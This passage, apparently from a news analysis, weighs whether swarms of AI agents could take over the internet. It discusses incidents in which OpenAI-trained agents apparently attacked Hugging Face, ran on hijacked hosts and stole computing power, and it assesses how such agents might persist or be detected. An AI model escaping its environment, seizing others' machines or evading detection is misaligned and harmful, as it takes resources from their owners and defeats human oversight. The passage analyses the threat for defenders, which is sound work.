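In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet might be six to twelve months away. Others find this far-fetched. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI's agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do, in test environments with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed the Hugging Face attack on negligence. They may be right about the cause, and better-secured tests would prevent some incidents. But hosts and police would have to find and stop the agents in much the same way whether the agents had rebelled or were following badly designed instructions.

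The objection that large models need scarce hardware is the best supported, because the hardware requirement follows from the size of the weights. Agents trying to run Kimi K3 would compete with paying customers for chips and have few hosts to choose from, though this constraint will weaken as smaller models improve.

Another objection is that owners notice when somebody steals their computing power. Companies with expensive chips plausibly would, since they would see the bill or find their own work running slowly. Evidence from ordinary machines suggests otherwise. Conficker stayed on its victims' computers for years, and few owners of open Ollama servers fixed known security flaws. A large model would strain a home computer far more than a worm does, so its owner might investigate, but that is a guess.

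Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did to analyse the July intrusion. But the company was searching its own records with full access to its own systems. A program that searched other people's computers for agents would need a court's permission.
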